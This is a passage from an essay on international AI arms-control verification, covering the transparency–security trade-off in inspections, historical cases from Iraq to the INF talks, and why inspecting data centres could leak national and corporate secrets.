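Here λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds within a given period, k is its cost, and Δ is how much more success is worth than being caught and punished. S is the benefit from the agreement that the other side can withdraw, and d is the probability of detecting an effort that has not yet succeeded. The left side is the expected loss from being found out, and the right side is the expected gain from trying.

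Suppose, with invented values, that Δ is 10, S is 3 and k is 0.1. If a secret effort has a 10 per cent chance of success in each period, monitoring must detect it at least 22 per cent of the time. If the chance of success is 20 per cent, the requirement rises to 54 per cent. Faster technologies therefore need much closer monitoring. The formula assumes that everyone learns at once when the effort succeeds. That is reasonable for a weapon a country tests in the open, but an AI model might stay secret. If it did, the 22 per cent requirement would rise to 33 per cent.

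If monitoring revealed only whether a country was cheating, the two sides could always reach an agreement, however great the temptation to cheat. But inspectors also learn things that would help their own country in a war or an arms race. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off. Beyond a certain point, the inspecting country would do better to exploit what it has learned than to keep the agreement, so the other country will not let inspectors see that much. If deterring cheating requires more monitoring than a country can safely allow, no agreement is possible.

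The office that concealed Iraq's weapons programmes also protected Saddam Hussein, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him. So he had good reason to obstruct inspectors even after he had suspended the programmes, but the United States took the obstruction as evidence of guilt.

Democracies have refused inspectors too. In the early 1930s Britain opposed inspections of air and land forces because they would have revealed how few military supplies it had. The minister in charge of the navy called this the "bareness of the cupboard", and officials feared that France would stop believing Britain's promise to defend it. Large warships were easier to limit because they took years to build in open shipyards. Governments could rely on spies and newspapers to monitor them, so the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 had no inspectors.

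The American and Soviet negotiators on intermediate-range missiles eventually found a way to avoid the trade-off. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised it could not accept them itself. It later suggested monitoring a single production facility with a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type, without revealing the design of other missiles.

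### Secrets in the same building

Daley applies the trade-off to AI, drawing on Jane Vaynman's later work with Tristan Volpe on technologies with both civilian and military uses. Vaynman and Volpe ask how easily outsiders can distinguish the two uses, and how widely the technology is integrated into other activities. A missile silo is easy to recognize and contains few unrelated secrets. A biotechnology plant can make beer, vaccines or germ weapons in the same tank, so inspectors have to look closely and may see valuable industrial processes.

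Satellites became harder to control as their civilian and military uses became harder to tell apart, which made them more like biotechnology than missile silos. When the superpowers discussed a ban on anti-satellite weapons in the late 1970s, Soviet negotiators wanted it to cover the Space Shuttle, because a craft that could repair a satellite could also disable one. The talks failed. Military AI may be even harder to control, because the difference between a civilian system and a weapon can lie in software that neither side will show the other. Governments can instead make rules about conduct, as they did in Shenzhen, but a rival may discover a breach only after it has caused harm.

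Daley places large AI data centres between missile silos and biotechnology plants. They are big and easy to find, but one data centre may serve commercial customers, intelligence agencies and the armed forces. An inspector who checks the size of a training run could also learn how quickly a country can assemble computing power, where its shortages are and how its best laboratory works. Even a series of yes-or-no answers could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and AI makes such inferences easier. Daley therefore wants any monitoring system to be "filterable", meaning that it reports compliance separately from other secrets and lets the inspected country check what the system has collected. Researchers have measured and reduced such leakage in six limited tasks, but nobody has shown that their methods would work against a determined government.

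He describes a vicious circle in which fear of spying leads a government to restrict inspectors, and the restrictions leave doubts about compliance. Opponents of the agreement use those doubts to demand stricter inspections, which increase the fear of spying. Better technology does not necessarily break the circle, because the same analysis that detects a forbidden run can also extract more secrets from permitted data.

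### Whether an open country gives up less

Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to do less harm to an open country than to a closed one. An open country's press has already published much of what inspectors would see, and civilian firms are more likely to own the sites. A closed country may be hiding corruption, economic weakness or divisions in its army as well as weapons.

This is partly true of AI. Planning records, company accounts and news reports already reveal where many American data centres are and roughly how large they are. In China, inspectors might find smuggled Nvidia chips and learn how badly American export controls were hurting Chinese developers. Washington could use that information to tighten the controls, so Beijing would have a strong reason to refuse a chip count even if it had kept its pledge. The two governments would probably have to agree in advance on what to do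 with smuggled chips.

Laboratories in an open country can have more to hide than laboratories in a closed one. Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their best models secret, while DeepSeek and Moonshot have published the weights of theirs. An inspection that risked exposing model weights could therefore harm the American companies more. The leading country also has more methods worth stealing, whatever its political system.

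An open country loses least from inspections of its civilian data centres, because a rival can already learn a good deal about them without inspectors. It has as much to lose as a closed country does from inspections of its classified sites, because its press and courts have revealed little about what happens there. A rival would also most want access to these sites, since a democracy that cheated would probably do it there.

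Domestic politics may make inspections harder for a democracy to accept. In the 1980s the Soviet military resisted inspections, but the political leadership overruled it after deciding that the military was mainly hiding waste and incompetence. An American president who wanted to let Chinese inspectors into private data centres would probably need a new law, and a formal treaty would need approval from two-thirds of the Senate. Opponents could argue publicly that any remaining way to cheat made the agreement worthless, and the companies could argue that any inspection was an opportunity for theft.
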